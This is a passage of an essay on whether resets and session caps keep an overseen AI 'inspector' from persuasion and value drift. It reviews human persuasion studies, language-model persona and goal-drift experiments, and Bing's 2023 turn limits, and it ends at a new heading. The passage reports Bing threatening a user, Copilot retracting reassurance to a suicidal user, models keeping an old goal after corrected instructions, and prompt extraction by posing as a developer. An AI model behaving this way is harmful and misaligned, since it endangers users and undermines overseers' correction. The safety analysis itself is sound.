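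That AI was telling the truth, or very nearly. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had a model argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were undecided about. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o increased belief about as much as it reduced it. A second conversation that corrected the claims could reverse the increase, which is encouraging for operators who have a second copy of a model check the first, although someone has to realise that a correction is needed.

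In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured the attitudes of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, usually for about nine minutes, and rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. A model set up to be as persuasive as possible moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 if they had disagreed at the start. In a follow-up a month after some of the conversations, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

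Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and the right instructions by up to 27%, mostly because the models put more factual claims into the conversation. The more persuasive models also tended to make more false claims. An inspector who takes pride in following the evidence could be especially susceptible to this method, since it works by supplying more apparent evidence than anyone can check in nine minutes.

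Attitudes towards famous politicians are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had a model argue for Kamala Harris with people likely to vote for Donald Trump in the 2024 US presidential election. These voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposing voters by about ten points. Many Americans had been arguing about Trump for nearly a decade, so they may have already heard most of the model's arguments.

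| Experiment | What it measured | Exposure | Last follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confrontation, larger early study | Value | Part of one session | 15 to 17 months | Equality 2.4 places higher than in the control group |
| Kindness exercise, Arieli and colleagues | Value | 30 minutes | Four weeks | About 0.4 standard deviations |
| Conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues | Belief | About 8 minutes | Two months | Nearly all of the effect |
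| Political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues | Attitude | About 9 minutes | One month | 36% to 42% of the effect |

All four exposures would fit in a one-hour episode, and the inspector could have six of the nine-minute conversations before the reset. The follow-ups make it less likely that participants were merely being polite to the experimenter, because few people would keep that up for months.

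### One earlier question

The order of survey questions can change people's answers without any argument. In a survey that Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published in 1950, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36% said yes. Interviewers first asked another group whether a communist country like Russia should let American reporters do the same. In that group, 90% said yes to the American reporters, and 73% then said yes to the communist ones.

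Question order also affected answers about American reporters. When the question about communist reporters came first, only 66% thought that Russia should admit American ones. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980, support for admitting communist reporters was 55% if that question came first and 75% if it came second.

These answers express attitudes, and people who answered differently may have had the same values. Many Americans probably believed in both fair treatment and keeping communists out, and had never had to choose between them. The earlier question reminded them of fairness a few seconds before they had to decide. If they had no settled view before they were asked, it makes little sense to call either answer their real one.

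The inspector will face many questions that the saved state never settled, and the order in which it reads the morning's post could determine its answers. A government that wanted leniency could first ask whether inspectors should treat every country alike, and only then mention a rival's unreported stockpile. A filter for false or manipulative statements would miss this because there are none to catch. Asking fresh copies the same questions in a different order would reveal it.

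### False reports of one's own opinion

People can also accept a view because they think they already hold it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes showed them the rejected face as if it were their choice. Participants often failed to notice the switch and readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

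Strandberg and colleagues gave people a questionnaire about their political opinions and secretly switched some of their answers to the opposite side. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again, their attitudes had moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was larger among people who had also given reasons for the altered answers.

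A copy of the inspector knows its predecessors' conclusions only from their notes. An attacker who could change one line, from "this ministry is hiding something" to "this ministry has been open with us", would not need to argue for the new view. The inspector might supply the arguments itself because it trusts its own earlier judgement. Operators could prevent this with ordinary precautions against forgery, which are much easier to get right than precautions against persuasion.

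Other well-known demonstrations of self-persuasion have held up poorly when repeated. Psychologists long taught that students who freely chose to write an essay against their own opinion would shift toward the essay's position more than students who were told to write one. In a large replication, having a choice made no difference, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*.

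### The first minute of thought

Time alone can change a decision. In *Please Take a Minute*, Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues (2023) repeatedly asked people to choose between keeping a dollar and giving it up so that someone else would receive an amount that ranged from nothing to ten dollars. Participants had 60 seconds for each choice and could change their answer as often as they liked. The computer then picked one of the 60 seconds at random and paid out according to their answer at that second. If they had not yet answered, no money was paid, so people had a reason to give their first reaction immediately and to change it as soon as they preferred something else.

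People gave their first answers after about five seconds. About two thirds changed their mind in at least one of ten choices, and when they did, they gave their last answer after about 25 seconds. With more thought, people paid more attention to how much good the dollar would do, rather than simply becoming kinder or more selfish. In the version where only the participant's own choice counted, the share who gave rose by about eight percentage points when the other person would get ten dollars, and fell by about three when the other person would get nothing.

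Kessler and colleagues conclude that preferences themselves changed over the minute. But people may have wanted to do good all along and needed 20 seconds to see what that required. On any single choice, about four in five people kept their first answer. The shift also seems to have a limit, since in other research the paper cites, a whole day of reflection had no effect on generosity.

On either interpretation, a cap can be too short. If an episode lasts five seconds, the operators get only the inspector's first reaction, and more resets only produce more first reactions. The values they chose the inspector for may show only after some thought. A choice about one dollar took 25 seconds, and a decision to accuse a government of breaking a treaty should take much longer. Shortening the episode to prevent persuasion would eventually leave too little time for the judgement the operators wanted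 to preserve.

### Emotion and stress

A brief episode can change decisions through mood as well as through values. In an experiment by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, people watched five minutes of either television comedy or a dull documentary, then judged whether it was acceptable to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. About 24% of those who had watched the comedy said yes, compared with 8% of those who had watched the documentary. The experiment had only 79 participants, so the true difference could be much smaller.

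Research on disgust is a reason to be cautious about relying on such results. Early experiments suggested that a bad smell or a dirty desk made people judge wrongdoing more harshly. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies in a 2015 meta-analysis and found an average effect of only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which disappeared after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

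Fear of death has produced more varied results. In experiments that *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* reviews, people who had just thought about dying cared more about the welfare of others, particularly if they had been fairly self-interested before. But when self-interested participants first read about an admirable student who pursued personal goals, thinking about death made them care less about others. Fear of death seems to have pushed people towards whatever ideal was on their minds. This line of research calls for caution, because a large multi-laboratory study failed to replicate one of its classic findings.

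Studies of acute stress and moral judgement are mostly small, and their results conflict. Researchers often induce stress with a standard test in which a person gives a speech and does mental arithmetic in front of unfriendly judges. One such study found that stressed people became less willing to harm one person to save several, while another found no overall effect on everyday moral decisions. This kind of stress doesn't reliably make people more selfish or cruel.

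The body's response to stress lasts long enough to fill an episode. Sally Dickerson and Margaret Kemeny combined 208 studies of the stress hormone cortisol and found that it usually peaks 21 to 40 minutes after the stress begins and returns to normal 41 to 60 minutes after it ends. If the inspector begins a ten-minute confrontation with a hostile official ten minutes into a one-hour episode, the hormone will peak during the second half and will not return to normal before the reset. Ordinary emotions vary much more in length. In a study by Philippe Verduyn and Saskia Lavrijsen, students recalling recent emotions reported that shame had typically lasted about half an hour and sadness about five days.

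An emotion can also keep affecting decisions after it has passed. Eduardo Andrade and Dan Ariely made some participants angry with a film clip and then let them accept or reject unfair offers of money. The angry participants rejected more offers, and they went on making similar choices after the anger had faded, apparently to stay consistent with their earlier ones. A reset would remove both the anger and the wish to be consistent, unless the decisions made in anger were carried over in the notes as precedents.

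Laboratory experiments induce only mild emotions because ethics committees don't allow researchers to tell participants that their families have died. An inspector may receive such news, so the weak effects of disgust and stage fright in the laboratory should give operators little reassurance.

### From average effects to one chosen message

Nearly all of these figures are averages over volunteers, which can hide large differences between people. In the 1970 self-confrontation experiment, students who read the original civil rights argument with happiness in place of freedom moved equality up by 2.3 places on average, but their individual changes had a standard deviation of 4.1 places. Some of that variation came from unreliable measurement, since the control group's changes had a standard deviation of 2.75 places. The rest suggests that the same few pages moved some students a long way and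 others hardly at all, which matters because an attacker needs to know only how one particular inspector responds.

Researchers also test only a few messages, whereas an attacker with a stolen saved state can try as many as computing power allows. Suppose letters from a certain source move the inspector's attitude by an average of five points on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of ten points across letters. An experimenter who sampled these letters at random would report a weak effect. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 letters would move the inspector about 37 points, and the best of a million about 54.

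Hackenburg and colleagues tried a limited version of this search. For some conversations, they trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade most, and sent that one. This made the AI more persuasive, even though the second model chose among only a handful of replies and the researchers could not return a participant to an earlier state to try another. The models in these trials date from 2025 or earlier, so the trials do not show how well today's models could do this.

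An attacker may not have to change a person's beliefs, attitudes or values to change what they do. In Stanley Milgram's first published experiment on obedience, in 1963, 26 of 40 men followed an experimenter's instructions to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest setting. The session took less than an hour. Many of the men sweated, trembled and protested as they did it, which suggests that their values had changed little and that a questionnaire on values might not have revealed a problem.

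These experiments set only an upper limit on how much exposure it takes to change someone's mind. That limit is eight minutes for one kind of change in belief in the conspiracy study, and a single question for one kind of change in attitude in the press survey.

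## Experiments on language models in short and long conversations

Researchers can try one argument on a language model, then start a new conversation and try a different argument from the same starting state. Psychologists can't do this with human volunteers. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its replies, and talking to the model does not change them. Within a conversation, the model's only record of what has happened is the text so far, called the context. A new conversation starts without that text and with the same weights, so the earlier argument doesn't affect it.

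Chatbots imitate people only loosely, but they learn from human text that shows how people respond to flattery, confidences and arguments. A model whose behaviour shifts during a long conversation may therefore be continuing the text roughly as a person would.

The comparison with emulated brains is limited, partly because experience would change an emulated brain, while a conversation leaves a model's weights unchanged. Most of the experiments also measure whether a model stays in character or follows its instructions, and a lapse in either is not clearly a change in values. Many of the models were small or are now well behind the best, so the difference between short and long conversations is more informative than the exact figures.

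### How conversations move a model out of character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how firmly three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) keep to the character of a helpful assistant. They instructed each model to play 275 other characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and asked every character the same 240 questions. While the model answered, they recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute and pass on. They averaged these for each character and for the model's ordinary replies.

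The Assistant Axis is the difference between a model's average activations when it replies as an assistant and its average activations when it plays other characters. A reply's position on this axis measures how closely the model's activations resemble its usual ones as an assistant. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily took on other identities. For example, when asked to act as an economist, Qwen began to describe being born in São Paulo.

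Lu and colleagues then had another AI play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. For each of four subjects, they ran 100 conversations, with five invented users who each raised 20 topics. The models stayed close to the assistant's usual position when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. All three models did this, whichever of three AIs played the user.

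The content of the messages explains much of the difference. The models stayed in character when users asked for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit, but left it when users confided something painful, pressed them to reflect on their own workings, or asked what their existence felt like. A checklist can be much the same whoever writes it, but the more personal messages invite a reply from someone with an inner life, which the assistant character does not clearly have.

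Leaving the assistant's character made bad behaviour more likely but did not guarantee it. Lu and colleagues also gave Qwen a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The second reply was harmful more often when the first was further from the assistant end of the axis, with a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5 across the models. But the demon role gave more harmful replies than the angel role, though both are about equally far from the assistant. The axis measures how far a model has moved from the assistant's character, but it is a poor measure of the values of the character it has moved to.

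### The latest message or the whole history?

If a model drifts away from its character step by step, each message should push it a little from its previous position. The latest message would then predict the change in position since the previous reply, but would predict the position itself poorly. If the model mostly reacts to what it has just read, the latest message should predict the position directly.

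Lu and colleagues tested this on 15,000 user messages for each model. The meaning of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. They concluded that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

This suggests that a painful confession would shift a model about as much in the first turn as in the fifteenth. Capping conversation length would still help if users took ten turns to confide, because the conversation would end first, but it would not help if a user began with the confession.

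The test has a weakness, however, because users choose their messages in response to what came before, so the latest message also carries information about the conversation's history. The analysis did not separate the effect of the message from the effect of the history. A stricter test is to give a model the same message twice, once after a long conversation and once at the start of a new one.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) compared 12 models' yes-or-no judgements in a new conversation with their judgements after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier ones, most of which had gone the same way. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was acceptable and whether a meal was healthy. The earlier judgements moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The probability shifted about twice as much for items that the model was unsure about in a new conversation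 as for the others.

The effect was as large after five earlier judgements as after fifty. It also made no difference whether five one-sided judgements came at the start, at the end or scattered through a conversation of fifty. Shortening these conversations from fifty items to five would therefore not reduce the effect. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for every item.

The size of this effect is uncertain because about 7% of the replies were too unclear to count as yes or no. Depending on what those replies meant, the true shift could be close to zero or nearly twice the reported one. The sign of the printed formula also conflicts with Temkit's description of the results, so the claim that verdicts moved towards the earlier ones rests on that description.

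A new conversation can make even less difference. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, questioned chatbots as if they were therapy clients, and many described their training as a painful childhood. Asking every question in a new conversation barely changed how often such themes appeared (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance). The therapist's manner mattered far more, and a reset can't remove an effect that the next episode's opening words will produce again. The chatbots' answers to an anxiety questionnaire reached the range for moderate or severe human anxiety in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and in none with a neutral one.

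A model's earlier replies affect some kinds of behaviour more than others. According to *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), a model that has just refused a request is especially likely to refuse again, while invented facts lead much less reliably to more invented facts. The carry-over disappeared when the conversation jumped between unrelated subjects. An inspector who works on one case for a whole episode would have the kind of coherent history in which the carry-over is strongest.

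### Does drift level off?

In *Drift No More*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied how models lose track of a goal. In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns, always in three bullet points, in a formal tone and in 100 to 200 words, while the user made conflicting requests, such as for a more conversational style and then a personal anecdote. In the other task, models played shop or airline customers who wanted, for example, to exchange a keyboard.

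At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for its next words with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model that had the original goal in front of it. The gap between them, D, is zero if the two models would write in exactly the same way. Dongre and colleagues describe its course with this equation:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

The gap at the next turn equals the current gap, plus a systematic push g that depends on the current gap, plus a random change η, minus the effect δ of any reminder of the goal. If g is negative when the gap is large, the gap returns towards a fixed level. In the experiments, the gap stayed around a level that differed between models instead of continuing to grow.

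To estimate that level, the researchers fitted a straight line, a + bD, to the changes from turn to turn. The expected change is zero at D = −a/b, which is 20.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 14.8 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

The slope b is more informative than the level. Adding the fitted change to the present gap gives a + (1 + b)D for the next turn, so 1 + b is the share of the present gap that carries over. For Llama 70B, b was −1.05, so almost none of the gap carried over. A gap that varied randomly around 15, independently of earlier turns, would give a slope of −1. The results therefore look more like a gap that never builds up than like drift that builds up and then levels off. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message matters most.

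Dongre and colleagues distinguish "context drift", in which a model loses relevant information from the conversation, from a departure from intended values. A model that writes four bullet points when asked for three has forgotten an instruction, much as an inspector can forget which form to use without becoming less honest.

Assigned characters fade gradually. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) told four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play a student with ADHD who is telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, a panel of models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average rating fell from 27.5 at the first check to 7.6 at the last, and it was still falling when the conversations ended.

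The decline was fastest early on. The fitted rate after the second check was about 2.4 points per check, so roughly eight of the 20 points were lost in the four turns between the first and second checks. Limiting conversations to four turns would have preserved most of the character, but little of it would have remained with a limit of 20.

Leins and colleagues suggest a reason their results differ from those of Dongre and colleagues. A customer who wants to exchange a keyboard keeps hearing about keyboards, so the goal keeps coming up in the conversation. A friend who asks about the school day says nothing that would remind the student to be distracted. The two studies also measured different things, and neither tested this explanation.

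Values that researchers assign in the opening instructions also fade. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers told models at the start of a 100-turn conversation to express either strong benevolence or its opposite. Models given either instruction drifted towards neutral, slightly faster when the instruction was negative. *Model vs. User* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which models expressed a value strongly in their first reply and then more mildly, closer to the user's level. Averages over whole conversations can hide this change. In one comparison, the model's assigned value seemed on average to prevail over the user's, but for two of the three models its influence had faded well before the end.

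These findings matter if operators have a general model imitate the inspector from a description. Over a long conversation, the model would probably lose the inspector's character and return to that of an ordinary assistant. A short episode prevents much of that. If the operators trained the model's weights to imitate the inspector, the character might fade less, although the assistant character also comes from training and models still lose it in some conversations.

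*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found much less gradual change. The researchers gave simulated people profiles from a large international survey of values, then compared each one's values in the first two conversations with their values across all the conversations. Even in the least stable model, only 6.4% shifted by the stricter measure. But many with moderate profiles ended up more traditional and more concerned with survival than those profiles specified. Since few shifted after the first two conversations, much of this change must have happened at the start, too early for any realistic time cap to prevent it.

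### Moral and political views

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest of these experiments to a test of values. Models answered questions about moral dilemmas and about requests that might be unsafe to answer, discussed the question with another model for ten rounds, and then answered again. After a debate, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted by 54.7% and Claude 4 Sonnet's by 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade with information, GPT-5's shift was 72.7%.

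The researchers also gave the models tasks in which each possible action implied a view. For example, a model that supports veganism might book a vegan restaurant. Stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while actions changed more as the conversation went on. A two-round limit would therefore have prevented more of the change in actions than in stated beliefs. This is encouraging for operators, who have more reason to worry about changes in an inspector's reports than in its opinions.

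Reading had smaller effects. Models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Grok 4's stated beliefs shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side, and GPT-5's by 13.5%. The shifts were even smaller when the models chose their own sources, perhaps because they saw more than one side.

The effect of length depended on the text. With two conservative books, the shift generally grew as the models read from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes). With two progressive books, most of any shift came early. An inspector can read 15,000 words, or about 20,000 tokens, in an hour, so a one-hour cap would prevent part of the conservative books' effect but hardly any of the progressive books'. Two books of each kind are too few to show that politics explains the difference.

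In Christiano's teams, copies would also talk to one another. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial subjects for 20 turns. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies started out much like those of other models, then moved towards a region of style and content typical of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. The replies reached that region whatever the subject, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

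When different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than if each had talked to a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. Claude Haiku's partners also began commenting on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku tends to do.

Some models softened the position the researchers had assigned them, Grok kept its position, and GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it, so opinions did not simply become more extreme. Much of the change the models shared was therefore in style. But copies of one inspector that discuss a case at length may all shift in the same direction, so it would be safer for them to vote before the discussion or keep it short.

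### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether goal drift carries over from one agent to another, using models that managed a fictional investment fund. The models were told to maximise profit, but worried stakeholders sent a stream of messages pressing them to invest in environmentally friendly companies instead. The researchers scored drift from 0, when all the money was invested in line with the instructions, to 1, when all of it was invested against them.

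Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its assigned goal, while the seven newer models drifted very little or not at all. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini at step 30, with the full record of its work in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, continued the drift and usually increased it. Models that reason at length before they act resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

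In another version, the instructions were to cut emissions first and switch to profit once the fund had passed a threshold. GPT-4o-mini managed the fund through the first phase and for ten more steps, and then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models recognised that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly, but they did not sell the environmental stocks that GPT-4o-mini had left in the portfolio. Only GPT-5.1 reliably corrected this within ten steps when the first phase lasted 32 steps, though Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning also did so when it lasted 16.

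The portfolio is the kind of carry-over that finished work can cause. A new inspector might judge every new factory fairly and still leave its predecessor's unjust sanctions in force, because nobody has asked it to review them.

A model's own history can also keep it pursuing an old goal after its instructions change. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did when it could reason first. Operators who correct an inspector's instructions partway through an episode may therefore need a reset for the correction to take effect.

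The inherited drift was much weaker in a second setting, a hospital emergency department, where most of the newer models recovered fully. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue of patients is simpler than managing a portfolio. The main takeover test with the fund relied on a single drifting run by GPT-4o-mini, so a different history might have produced stronger or weaker drift in the newer models.

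The hospital setting also shows why a departure from instructions is poor evidence that a model's values have become worse. The model was instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones and pressured to treat the sickest first. Many people would approve of a model that drifted toward treating the sickest first.

### Reminders and other alternatives to a reset

Repeating the original instructions is the simplest way to restore an inspector's character without erasing its memory. When Dongre and colleagues reminded the simulated customers of their goals at the fourth and seventh turns, the gap between the customers and GPT-4.1 shrank by 6% to 12%. An AI judge's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals rose from just under 3 out of 5 to about 3.4.

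The results of the rewriting task were less clear. Reminders lowered the estimated level for Llama 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for Llama 70B from 14.8 to 15.7. The 17.6 estimate is also doubtful. With reminders, the fitted slope for Llama 8B was −2.44. At that slope, the gap's distance from 17.6 would change sign and grow by 44% each turn, so the gap would never settle there.

Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in their simulated students. After the second check, a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed the decline by 22% to 27%, and repeating the full description of the student slowed it by 35% to 38%. The most effective reminder was a short correction written by a separate model, which compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the first check. This slowed the decline by 87%, but the average rating still fell from 26.6 to 18.9.

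Reminders sent only when the system detected drift worked no better overall than reminders sent at fixed times, perhaps because the character had already drifted before the reminders arrived. An overseer of the inspector might help more by pointing out exactly what has changed than by trying to choose the right moment to speak.

Lu and colleagues intervened inside the model instead. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis. Let h be the model's activations at one layer, v the direction of the axis and τ the minimum. Wherever the component of h along v falls below τ, the method raises it to τ:

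h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The experiments applied capping to every token in several layers of Qwen and Llama, with the minimum set near the average for ordinary assistant replies. When the models were instructed to play harmful characters, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional understanding.

The researchers also replayed a conversation in which a lonely user grew attached to Llama and eventually spoke of leaving the world behind. Without capping, the model had endorsed the idea. Given the same messages with capping on, it recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. Unlike a reset, capping left the conversation intact. But capping holds a model to a character, and an inspector convinced by the scholar's case for secret weapons might leave them out of the report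 while remaining calm and professional.

Operators could also tell a model to disregard what it has read. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested this with factual questions. A simulated user pressed a model with growing insistence to accept a wrong answer, then withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it. Shnaidman ran seven fairly small models on two sets of 500 questions and counted in how many of the 14 combinations the model returned to almost the same answers as in a conversation without pressure.

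| What happened after the pressure | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asked the model to ignore the earlier claim | 2 |
| The user admitted that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| A system-level instruction warned against the claim | 2 |
| The model checked its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the facts of the task replaced it | 12 |
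| The researcher deleted the conversation or cut out the pressure | 14 |

The perfect score for deletion is unsurprising because deletion leaves the model with almost the same text as a conversation without pressure. The failures of the instructions are more informative. On one set of questions, Mistral 7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9% without pressure, 92% under pressure and still 75% after the user asked it to ignore the claim. Deleting just the most insistent messages reduced the effect a little, but the effect disappeared only when all the pressure was deleted.

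The model's own replies also stayed in the context, so part of the remaining effect may have been the model's tendency to agree with itself. In either case, telling an inspector to forget the ministry's letter would be a poor substitute for using one that had never read it.

The neutral summaries, which resemble the notes that one copy leaves for the next, removed most of the effect in 11 combinations. This is a good result for operators who can't discard everything. In the other three combinations, the answers still differed from those given after a fresh start, although the summary contained no argument for the wrong answer.

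Shnaidman found that adding trusted evidence pointing to the right answer undid much of the damage, even with the whole conversation left in place. Accuracy was 93% with this evidence, compared with 37% after an ordinary request to ignore the claim. The evidence came from the test's own answer key, however. Operators could supply similar evidence about a disputed delivery date if they had the factory's records, but they have no answer key for whether an inspector should ever keep a weapon secret.

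## Session limits and lasting memory in deployed chatbots

In February 2023, after ten days of strange and sometimes hostile conversations with the public chatbot in its Bing search engine, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and started each conversation with an empty context, so the limit made its episodes very short. Microsoft then raised the limit in steps, which makes the case a rough trial of what a cap can do for a system in daily use.

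### Bing's five-turn limit

The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. According to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*, the chatbot wrote that it wanted to hack into computers and spread misinformation, declared its love for Roose and argued that his marriage was unhappy. Roose, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023), explained that this persona, "Sydney", emerged when a user steered an extended conversation away from search and towards personal topics. His conversation was both long and personal, and Lu and colleagues' experiments suggest that personal messages alone can move a model out of character.

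In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft reported trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions and gave two explanations. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Only the first explanation is directly about session length, although Microsoft thought the second problem took a lot of prompting to produce.

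On 17 February, Microsoft announced the cap in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. Users were limited to five turns per session and 50 per day, with one question and its reply counting as a turn. Microsoft expected the cap to have little effect on most people, because the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Many users still wanted longer chats back, and four days later Microsoft allowed a sixth turn, according to its post *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, credited engineering progress for the rise to ten turns, which Digital Trends covered in March in *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). Windows Central joked in *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* that the increases could become a weekly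 story. They continued through the spring, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Microsoft |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Digital Trends |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Digital Trends |
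| Mid-March | 15 | 150 | Windows Central |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 | Tech Newsday |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Windows Central |

The strange conversations may have become rarer after the cap, and users' complaints changed. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's tinkering with ChatGPT-powered Bing is doing more harm than good*, users now found the chatbot boring and disliked how it broke off after five replies.

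The turn limit may not explain the improvement. On the same Friday, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*, Microsoft also seems to have stopped the chatbot from discussing itself, which had been the subject of many of the oddest exchanges. In *The new Bing* (2023), a document on its safety measures, Microsoft listed the turn limit as its remedy for "conversational drift" but also said it was changing the system daily. No group of users kept the old limits for comparison.

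By the end of March, Microsoft again allowed conversations longer than 15 questions, the length at which it had first noticed trouble. It later raised the limit to 30, so it presumably did not see the problem return on the same scale. Either the daily changes had made long conversations safer, or length had been only part of the problem.

### Disturbing replies in short conversations

Some of the most alarming replies came early enough in a conversation to fit under Microsoft's session cap. Simon Willison's *Bing* (2023) collected transcripts two days before Microsoft imposed the cap. In one, a student named Marvin von Hagen asked Bing for its honest opinion of him and whether protecting its rules mattered more to it than not harming him. In what was apparently its first reply, Bing called him a potential threat, said its rules mattered more, and threatened to go to the authorities.

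Von Hagen obtained Bing's confidential instructions with a single message in which he posed as an OpenAI developer, and he tweeted about them. In a later conversation, Bing had no memory of the attack, but it searched the web before answering and found his tweets. A reset can't erase what people have published about earlier episodes, and a copy that can search the web can find it.

Another user asked Bing to recall their previous conversation and then pointed out that nothing had appeared. Bing wrote that this made it feel sad and scared, and ended by asking why it had to be Bing Search. The exchange Willison reproduces is five turns long. He cautioned that this was a language model predicting text after absorbing too much science fiction, not a machine in an existential crisis. Still, a reminder that Bing forgot everything between sessions prompted the reply, and anyone who met an inspector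 that reset every hour could give it the same reminder.

The five-turn cap would have prevented a quarrel about the film *Avatar: The Way of Water*, though not the error that started it. A user asked where the film was showing, and Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 and the film was not out yet. In Willison's extracts, Bing was wrong about the year by the fourth turn, but it did not accuse the user of wasting its time until the eighth or demand an apology until the twelfth.

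A year later, Microsoft's chatbot, by then called Copilot, produced similar replies in what look like brief exchanges. In *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, Davalos and Bass (2024) describe one in which the data scientist Colin Fraser asked about suicide. Copilot first told Fraser he had a lot to live for, then took it back and ended with a devil emoji. Microsoft blamed prompts that users had crafted to bypass its safety systems, but Fraser denied using any trick. Even a one-turn limit would not have prevented this, because the change happened within a single reply.

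Other Copilot users shared a prompt that produced a persona called SupremacyAGI, which demanded worship. When a reporter tried the same prompt for International Business Times UK's *Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells*, Copilot introduced itself as a friendly assistant. Microsoft had probably changed the system by then, but chatbot replies vary, so one failed attempt is weak evidence of a change.

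These cases show that some changes can happen within a handful of turns, and in Fraser's case within one. We can't tell from them how often short conversations go wrong, because people post the strangest replies they get.

### Safeguards that weaken over long conversations

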